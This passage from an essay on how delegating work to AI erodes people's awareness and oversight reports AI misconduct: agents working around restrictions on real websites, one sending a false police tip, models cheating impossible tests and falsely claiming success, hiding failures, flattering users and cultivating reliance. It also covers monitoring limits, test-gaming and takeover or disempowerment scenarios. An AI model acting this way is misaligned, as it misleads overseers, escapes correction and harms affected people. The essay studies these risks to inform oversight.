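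Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply, though it ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 as they varied the other settings. In the equations alone, a highly skilled society that delegates little remains stable until K reaches 1. Capability collapses earlier in the simulation because random variation pushes some people across the boundary, and they then draw others after them.

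They also simulated a rule that people must do a fifth of their tasks without AI. At K = 0.90, this raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which the paper reports as 92% more capability preserved. But people in the simulation start at about 0.8, so they still lose more than 60% of their capability. Capability stays above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient, only when people do 40% of their tasks without AI.

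The paper's main test against real data uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three shared parameters, the equation for H accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. This fit supports neither the threshold nor the benefit of practice. It uses the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation, and does not use the equation for delegation or the capability of AI. Students also took the 2022 test before the release of ChatGPT.

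The fit is weak evidence even about the internet. In 2003 Indonesia had very little internet access but much lower scores than Finland, the opposite of what the equation would predict if every country had started from the same level. The calculation must therefore have given each country its own starting level. Countries differ far more from one another than they change over time, so most of the match probably comes from those starting levels. The average score across richer countries fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018, then by 17 between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that they cannot show cause, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

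They also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their own equation doesn't support this. With their standard values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01), people who start with no skill and stop delegating reach a capability of 0.5 in about 92 steps. The paper's estimate of 2,000 steps assumes that they keep learning at the very slow initial rate, but in the equation, learning speeds up as they improve. With the standard forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, capability also takes about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation, so recovery would be slow but would take no longer than the loss.

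### Do people gain other skills instead?

People who stop doing one kind of work usually start doing another. Accountants who no longer add up columns by hand have more time to ask what the totals mean, and few clients would want them to go back. An engineer who delegates programming to AI may get better at designing systems, writing precise instructions or spotting bad code.

Park, Kim and Han tried to answer this objection by adding a second skill to their model. When AI could do only the first skill and people spent all the time they saved on the second, their total capability ended up slightly higher than before. When AI could do both, people lost both. But that loss follows from the assumption that people delegate whatever AI does well, which the simulation cannot test.

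People can also learn by studying what the AI produces. When Huang and Vishnoi added this to their model, heavy delegators kept some skill, but always less than the AI's. If users learn from the AI at half the forgetting rate in the table, someone who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.5 ends up with a skill of about 0.17.

Both models treat doing the work and judging it as one skill, which is a more serious problem. A supervisor who reads an AI's code every day might, with that practice, get better at finding faults while getting worse at writing code. The programming trial gives some reason to doubt this, because the AI group did worst on questions about faults, but its participants were learning something new and had little time to study the assistant's answers. None of these studies measured how well experienced people find errors in an AI's work after months of supervising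 it.

A longer trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign experienced workers to use AI freely, to delegate a fixed share of their tasks to it, or to work without it, for a year or more. Every few months, all the workers would do some tasks unaided and review AI work in which the researchers had planted errors. At the end, the researchers would take the AI away and measure how long the workers took to recover.

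If the free users got worse at unaided work but kept finding the planted errors, the objection would be largely right, at least for supervisors. If they got worse at both, supervision would be at risk even with loyal and capable AI. Huang and Vishnoi's model predicts, more specifically, that free users who start with similar skill will split into a group that improves and a group that declines, depending on how much they delegated early on. If everyone declined at about the same rate, ordinary forgetting would be enough to explain it.

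## What people overseeing delegated AI work can still see

AI companies have gone further than most in delegating their own work to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed documents with the US securities regulator in October 2026, before listing its shares. According to a summary of the filing by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

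These figures measure who typed the code more than who controlled the work, because an agent can write a thousand lines to carry out one instruction. Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 coding sessions by roughly 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

### Who leads the research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed metrics that come closer to measuring control: how much of AI research and development AI does itself, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

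According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", still under human supervision. About 90% of the work is "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. That 90% presumably includes the 26% that Claude leads, since the two shares add up to more than 100%.

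Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. This lets the company classify far more work than people could read, but it also means the adviser is rating its own share of the work. If the models tend to misjudge who led a project, people will notice only by rating a sample themselves. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be rating error alone, but the exact level is less reliable than the upward trend.

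Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure what to make of it.

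### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so perception, the simplest level of situational awareness, now depends on choosing what to look at.

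*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the company's study does not examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, but a person with many agents waiting for answers will be tempted to answer quickly.

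The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when one part does. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100, and review rises from 20% of the total to 71%. Even if writing took no time, the project would still take 20 hours. At that point, a company could save time only by cutting review, which is also how its engineers find out what the agents did.

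Wilmers and colleagues found that employees respond with "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. Nobody could supervise so many agents without such tools, but a supervisor who relies on them sees the work indirectly. If the agents also write the summaries that the tools display, the supervisor is in much the same position as the Qianlong emperor, who could read the original letters but usually read his clerks' summaries.

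Reading a sample of the original logs reveals common faults but usually misses rare ones. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. If one agent's log for a day takes ten minutes to read, reading all of them would take 5,000 hours, or a full day's work for 625 people. Six or seven people could read 1% of the logs. A fault that affects one log in 20 would turn up about 15 times in their sample, but they would have a 99% chance of missing a harmful action that appears in only one log. To catch rare events, a company has to rely on automated monitors, and its staff then see mostly what the monitors flag.

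### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found and reported the incident about two months later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip was one of several incidents Anthropic described that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

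Anthropic could later say which model had sent the tip and in which month, so it presumably had a record of the event. Anthropic failed at perception because nobody had picked that record out from the others. This is a milder failure than Centro's, where the directors had read the relevant papers and still missed their meaning. The failure did little harm because the tip ended up as spam. If the tip had been convincing enough for detectives to follow up, a two-month delay would have been far too long.

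Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension limits what an unnoticed action can do, but it doesn't help anyone notice sooner. The report covers only the incidents that Anthropic found, so it cannot show how many others happened or how long incidents typically go unnoticed.

### What developers know about the code they approve

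Many developers admit to approving code they don't fully understand, and Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons in their review of research on supervising agents. People who use a coding agent have to supervise it while doing their own work. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and nearly every request is harmless, so people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Researchers call this *approval fatigue*.

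An agent's output is also hard to follow. The agent produces written reasoning, plans, commands and messages to other programs faster than anyone can read them, and some of this changes or disappears as it works. A developer who asks why the agent changed its plan may find no usable answer.

Developers take shortcuts by trusting the agent's plan and tests that pass. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that calculates refunds, and the agent misunderstands the rule for partial refunds. The plan includes "handle partial refunds", which is what the engineer wanted. If the agent then writes tests based on the same misunderstanding, the program passes them all despite the error.

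That engineer can say roughly what the agent did, because she has read the plan. She can explain the code only by repeating the agent's explanation, and she will probably predict that partial refunds will work. But she can check the program without the agent's help by entering a partial refund whose correct amount she already knows. This takes a minute if she knows the refund rules well enough to choose a case that would expose an error.

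Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. Experienced developers also relied too much on the agent when they worked in a programming language they didn't know. The review doesn't report how often competent people fall into these habits.

Passing tests and an agent's claims of completion are least reliable when the agent cannot do the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results from deliberately impossible coding tasks. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Most requests at work are possible, so the everyday rates should be much lower. But developers often delegate a task because it is hard, and they may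 not know whether it is possible.

Anthropic's hiring could affect how many people can catch such errors later. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and that its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a particular field. That may suit the current work, but today's reviewers learned to judge code largely by writing it in junior jobs, and future reviewers may not get that practice. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

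### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has several steps, and some have much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People who only watch an automated system lose attention and awareness | Decades of experiments |
| Long use of AI weakens the skills needed to judge its work | A small number of recent studies, many of them short |
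| People who supervise agents therefore review less well | Reports of fatigue and shortcuts, but no count of missed errors over months |
| Developers train and evaluate AI partly on human approval | Common practice |
| Careless approvals train agents to produce work that is easier to approve and harder to judge | Conjecture |

The last step would turn a problem for each supervisor into a problem with the AI itself. Suppose an agent can describe its plan in full or give a smooth summary that glosses over the risks. Reviewers approve the full description 85% of the time, whether they are alert or tired. Alert reviewers approve the smooth summary only 70% of the time, because they notice the gaps, but tired ones approve it 95% of the time. If a developer then trains the agent to get more approvals, it learns to describe its plans in full unless more than 60% of the reviews come from tired people,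 in which case it learns to gloss over the risks.

With these invented figures, the loop occurs only if a large majority of reviewers are careless, and that majority would have to be even larger if the alert ones were stricter. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. Their best evidence is that people tend to prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them more than another person would. That shows approval can reward the wrong thing, but nobody has shown that tired supervisors have made coding agents harder to oversee.

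A related worry is that agents could learn which mistakes people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files or quietly using a different source than they were told to. They suggest that an agent able to predict what its supervisor won't inspect could hide its failures there, though this is again conjecture.

The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. These are good reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. The paper mentions early evidence that people's brains show weaker connectivity when they write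 essays with AI, but this is hard to interpret because a brain may do less while a tool does the work.

AI developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues are probably right that this weakens human correction. But it also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because a tired person's approval matters less if developers don't train on it.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of scenarios in which AI agents could go wrong in 209 occupations. Of these, 21.3% concern workers losing skills or the ability to oversee, mostly where AI helps a worker rather than replaces one. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote nearly all the scenarios, and workers who rated a sample found them plausible, with an average of about 4 out of 5. The paper therefore shows what workers find believable about their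 jobs rather than what has happened in them. It also points out that incident databases record visible harm, so they will mostly miss a skill that fades over several years.

### Safety research that misleads without a disloyal AI

Supervision is especially hard when the delegated work is research into whether AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a popular plan for *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Under this plan, researchers first confirm that today's agents are not *scheming*, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Those agents then help study the next, more capable model and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, the new model helps study its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time.

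The plan could fail if an early agent was scheming. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, but then people would know it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask what happens if no agent is scheming. They argue that the research could still contain serious errors that neither the agents nor the people notice, and that the company would then release a dangerous model in good faith.

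A task is *crisp* if experts can readily agree on whether an answer is right, as with proving a theorem, and *fuzzy* if they may not agree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define one. Supervision is harder when human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, and safety research depends on at least two tasks of this kind.

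Nobody can safely give a suspect AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. The people overseeing the AI then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

The other is combining evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. Researchers have four tests, each of which catches a scheming model 80% of the time and never flags one that isn't scheming. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes all four has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all four tests rely on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would then pass every one. A model that passes all four now has about a 1 in 90 chance of scheming. Adding a hundred more tests with the same assumption would make the report look far more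 thorough but would barely change that probability.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and training removes 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. It now makes half as many errors as before, but 90% of them are subtle.
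- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might give a test for scheming a file name that includes the word "scheming", which would tell the model what the test was for.
- Copies of one model share their training, so a second copy may repeat the first one's error instead of catching it.
- Agents can produce so much research that people cannot keep track of which results depend on which assumptions.
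- Later research may use arguments that no human can follow.

Scientists usually correct their errors through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave the idea up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get this chance, because a company that trusts a mistaken assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

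This argument is mostly theoretical, with no estimate of how likely such an outcome is. The errors cited from current models are often fairly easy to catch. Many failures are also mild enough to learn from, as the false police tip was, so the claim that safety research lacks safe feedback applies best to a model that behaves well until it can do great damage. But the argument identifies a problem that remains even when the adviser is loyal, because a supervisor can't detect a sincere mistake by looking for lies.

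### Can AI judge the research instead?

AI agents already do well at alignment research when somebody can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable faults in small AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A supervisor who doesn't fully understand a method can still check such work by measuring the faults again.

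Judging which research is worth doing is a much less clear-cut task. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to pick the better one in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The model's score amounts to about 55 pairs, nine more than random guessing would get on average. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, and taking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely.

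Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test that November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. A score below chance could mean that a model consistently prefers what the experts reject, but with so few pairs, a small shortfall could also be bad luck.

If people agree with the labels only about three times in four, the labels are not a very firm standard, and a model could sometimes be right when it disagrees with them. The results still give a supervisor little reason to let current models choose the research. They also suggest that the supervisor would choose better than the model, though far from reliably.

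The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports more encouraging results from an internal Anthropic experiment, which tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. These results may differ from those in *TASTE* because the choices were of a different kind. Researchers can often tell within hours whether the next step in an experiment was a good idea, while a proposal for safety research may take years to prove its worth. If that is the reason, AI's judgment will improve sooner on everyday research decisions than on the ones people most need help with.

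### What AI lets a supervisor see

People who supervise AI agents also have advantages that no king or minister had. A company can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes, then check those records for anything the agent left out of its report. It can also restart the agent from the same point with one instruction changed and see what the agent does differently.

A log provides independent evidence of what an agent did only if the agent cannot edit it. The agent's account of why it acted may not be accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that some of the signals overseers rely on are weakening as models improve, and that no other method can yet fully replace them.

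AI can also find errors that people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human experts 63% of the time. The model also reported some faults that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. Such a critic helps most if its weaknesses differ from those of the model that wrote the code. Bowkis and colleagues warn that two nearly identical models may miss the same errors.

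Go offers good evidence that people can learn from an AI much better than they are. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After AI began to beat the best humans in 2016, players made markedly better moves and tried more new ideas. But professionals study with AI and then play their matches without it, so they keep practising and soon find out whether they have learned anything. An engineer who delegates her programming gets neither the practice nor the feedback unless she arranges it.

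Someone who delegates work to an AI can still end up knowing more than she did before. Suppose she is responsible for 200 files of old code that she has never had time to read. An agent can list every place in them that calculates a refund, explain how each one works and point out where two of them disagree. If she opens five of those files herself and finds the explanations correct, she has good reason to believe most of the rest, and she now understands how the system calculates refunds. She would learn much less if she only asked the agent to fix the refunds and tell her when it was done.

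## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI

Software agents differ from ministers in ways that could make a principal's loss of awareness milder or worse. Since 2019, researchers have debated the closely related question of whether more capable agents leave their principals worse off.

### Christiano, Hanson and the child monarch

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described how people might lose control without any sudden attack by machines. He argued that trial and error can teach a machine to do anything that people can score quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. It can't so easily teach a machine to help Bob work out whether he should, because people can't quickly score the result. As machines improve, society gets much better at hitting targets like profit or reported crime, which are only proxies for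 what people want. Eventually, hitting the targets no longer gives people what they want. Police forces might cut complaints by hiding their failures, and investors who hope to change the world might be "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact". People can fix bad targets for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to fix unaided.

Christiano also feared that training would produce some AI systems that seek influence. These systems would score well because pleasing the people in charge is a good way to get influence, and they would look harmless until a war or some other shock made many automated systems fail together. Leaders could also lose control without such a shock, and discover it when they give an order that nobody carries out. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

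The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agents gives little support for this. An agent who knows things the principal can't see can earn extra pay, which economists call an *agency rent*. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in line with the work, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much to her agents but still gains overall. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble when everything else is equal. Most of their models assume agents who reason perfectly, and the principals still lose only modest amounts. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom would do worse by choosing a more capable adviser.

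Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered in 2020, after consulting several economists. Christiano told them that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. He thought AI systems would collect ordinary rents, and the harm would come later from how they used the influence they had built up. By analogy, a standard model includes a guard's wages but not the harm he does if he saves them, buys a gun and shoots the king.

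Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found two. Nearly all the others assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. That assumption fails in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI to make the oceans less acidic and it does so by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Small changes in assumptions can also reverse a model's conclusions, so results from one setting transfer poorly to another. Hanson objected that critics can say this about any theory, and that he had only put the burden of proof on people who think AI is a special case.

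Hanson is right that economics offers no general reason to fear able agents, but this is weak reassurance because economists have hardly studied the case in dispute. Christiano's scenario is coherent, but he offered no evidence of how likely it is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives Hanson some support by showing that a principal can sensibly delegate to a very capable agent whose goals differ somewhat from hers, if the agent has access to better opportunities than she does. But that wider access could also lead the agent into worse problems.

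Hanson asks whether the child ends up better off, which is a different question from whether the child understands the kingdom. In the worked example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, a strong adviser raised the principal's payoff by half and cut her chance of being informed by two-thirds. Hanson's monarch could likewise grow richer every year under excellent regents and reach twenty without having decided anything. The child might eventually catch up with the regents, but people who oversee AI won't catch up with the systems if the systems keep improving faster than people do.

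### Kings who became figureheads

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if no AI seeks power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI does most of the work, other states could also become less responsive. A company or country that keeps people in charge would fall behind its competitors, and those that grew rich from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws require. People would also need AI to review the results.

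David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, compared this with the history of the English monarchy in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. He said that kings once owned everything and somehow became figureheads with little freedom to act. English aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He fears that people will become the "useless head of state of this giant machine economy that you don't understand". Duvenaud said he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the income. He also told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he was an amateur in these subjects and hoped historians would do better.

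The history of English kings fits the comparison badly. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson, pointed out that Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and that James II tried again and was deposed. The French later executed Louis XVI. All three lost to armed opponents, and better reports from their ministers would not have saved them. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. The commenter saw one closer parallel in aristocrats who read writers like Voltaire and sincerely came to believe that they should have less power.

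Davidson's own criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how the people at the top would lose control. People who own capital would receive the income that AI earns. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most, and truthful AI would warn them in time to coordinate. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few hands unless AI is misaligned. He guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

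In the same notes, Davidson tried to make the best case for the paper's argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and might deceive themselves about having stopped. He still thought the companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. One of the paper's authors replied to the notes that holding an office doesn't guarantee control of it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much to raise or how to spend it.

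Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline. People form movements, governments change course, and societies rarely slide towards disaster without resisting. The objection is fair, though Jedlička expects the resulting conflict to do a lot of damage.

Kulveit and colleagues have described a plausible mechanism without showing how strong it is. Davidson has found a gap in the argument, but his answer depends on leaders who recognise truthful advice and act on it. At Barings, staff said that the cash requests could not be right, but the money still went to Singapore. The history of lost awareness also supports only part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because people who are no longer needed could lose their influence even if they understood what was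 happening. That stage may be some way off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, and each of those teams would still include a human principal.

### Human and AI advisers compared

Some differences between AI agents and human advisers make principals more likely to lose sight of their own domain, and others make this less likely. The table shows the judged effect of each difference, compared with a human adviser of similar ability.

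| Feature of AI advisers | Loss of awareness | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| Little personal ambition | Somewhat less likely | Moderately sure for current agents, unsure about later ones |
| Detailed records | Less likely if somebody reads them | Fairly sure |
| Repeatable tests | Less likely where faults are common | Fairly sure, but much less so for rare or slow faults |
| Speed and volume | More likely | Very sure |
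| Rivals on demand | Could go either way | Unsure |
| Shared errors | More likely | Fairly sure for copies, less sure across companies |
| Ease of switching them off | Less likely now, perhaps more likely later | Unsure |

### Motives

Bismarck and Nick Leeson both had personal stakes in their work, Bismarck his position and Leeson a bonus. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but this will probably change once agents act for many people and companies with different aims. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials, if people succeed in controlling them, would not take bribes or build up a following.

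But an agent can mislead without ambition. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, even when those users have asked them not to. The paper assumes nothing about what the agents intend. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an agent with the same incentives as its principal may still do something the principal doesn't want, because the two know different things.

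Training an adviser to win approval could have effects much like ambition. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only talk. Write ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice. After each message, the share becomes

(1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the person starts by following none of the advice. If plain answers have an η of 0.02, the person follows 15% of the advice after ten messages and eventually levels off at 29%. If flattering answers have an η of 0.10, the figures are 54% and 67%.

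An adviser gains from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's example, the adviser that earns the most approval answers plainly in sessions of 15 rounds but cultivates reliance in sessions of 16. It can recommend exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a reviewer who checks each message for bad advice would find nothing wrong.

Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and the values of η and δ above are invented. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, as a well-informed principal would. Still, it shows how an adviser that doesn't seek power could gain a good deal of it.

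### Records and tests

Detailed logs show more about what an agent did than about why it did it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the principal sees only an agent's traces, not its internal condition. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even seeing an agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intentions. Nobody could directly observe Bismarck's intentions either, so AI supervisors are no worse off in this respect. They are more likely to fail as Barings did, when its London office had a file showing Leeson's secret account but nobody analysed it.

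A principal can also ask an AI 300 test questions in an afternoon. If it answers them all correctly, she can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of questions like those. A minister would not agree to such a long test, and he would behave differently once he knew he was being tested.

AI systems may do the same. Christiano warned that if people give influence to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system seeking influence. A test in short sessions would also miss an adviser like Oberman's, which cultivates reliance only in longer relationships. And the agent may change after the test, for example when its vendor releases an update.

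### Speed and volume

The Yongzheng emperor fell behind with his record-keeping at about 37 private letters a week. Anthropic's agents already work several times as many hours as its staff. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment, but AI companies are moving towards more systems with less human labour in each deployment.

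AI's speed also removes a protection that slow principals used to have. News from a Chinese province took weeks to reach the emperor, but a bad governor also needed months to ruin the province. An AI agent can copy one mistake into a thousand files before its supervisor next checks its work. The supervisor can use AI to help her search all those files, but then it is her intermediary as well as her adviser. The difference in speed is the most certain entry in the table because it doesn't depend on AI's goals or honesty.

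### Rivals and copies

Rulers often learned about one adviser's failings from another. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes a theory by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which advocates select the facts that suit them, but competition restrains them because the losing side can appeal. A principal can arrange such a contest between AI agents in minutes. But human rivals have their own sources and a real interest in catching each other out, and AI agents may have neither.

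In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model from Meta debate questions with one right and one wrong answer. A single copy working alone got 70% right. Debate raised this to 74% when nine copies were honest and the researchers had told one to mislead, but lowered it to 44%, worse than a coin toss, when one was honest and nine were misleading. A principal who can't judge the arguments may not know whether most of her advisers are honest. Weber's tsars also had rival ministries, and learned little from their memoranda.

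Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If N advisers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 between honest copies, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent advisers. Adding more hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Models from four different developers had a correlation of 0.40, so ten advisers drawn from different families would be worth about 2.2.

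Much of the similarity seems to come from training on human preferences. This training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model with 8 billion parameters, and the rise was similar in a version with 70 billion. Both models are far smaller than the best current ones, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have made errors look more alike than they usually are.

Larger models show the same tendency. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human range comes from other research, and some correlation is unavoidable. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance and it happens, they are wrong by the same amount even if they worked independently.

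Spiro found no detectable effect of the models' errors on the forecasts of a skilled online community. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so this is weak reassurance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. If that continues, a second AI will become less useful for checking the first as models improve, while people's need for a check grows.

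Human advisers also share blind spots. Nearly everyone in charge at Barings believed Leeson's trades were riskless. But a principal who consults two ministers knows that they went to the same school, while one who consults two AIs may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Taking the work back

William II got rid of Bismarck within days, while the US Coast Guard needed years to take back control of its shipbuilding. Dismissing an AI is easier still, because a company can cancel a subscription in a minute and the agents have no army, pension rights or political allies. But somebody then has to do the work, and at a company where agents do most of it, the staff couldn't simply take over, even if they had kept all their skills. The company would more probably switch to another supplier's AI, which would protect it against a bad supplier but not restore its own understanding.

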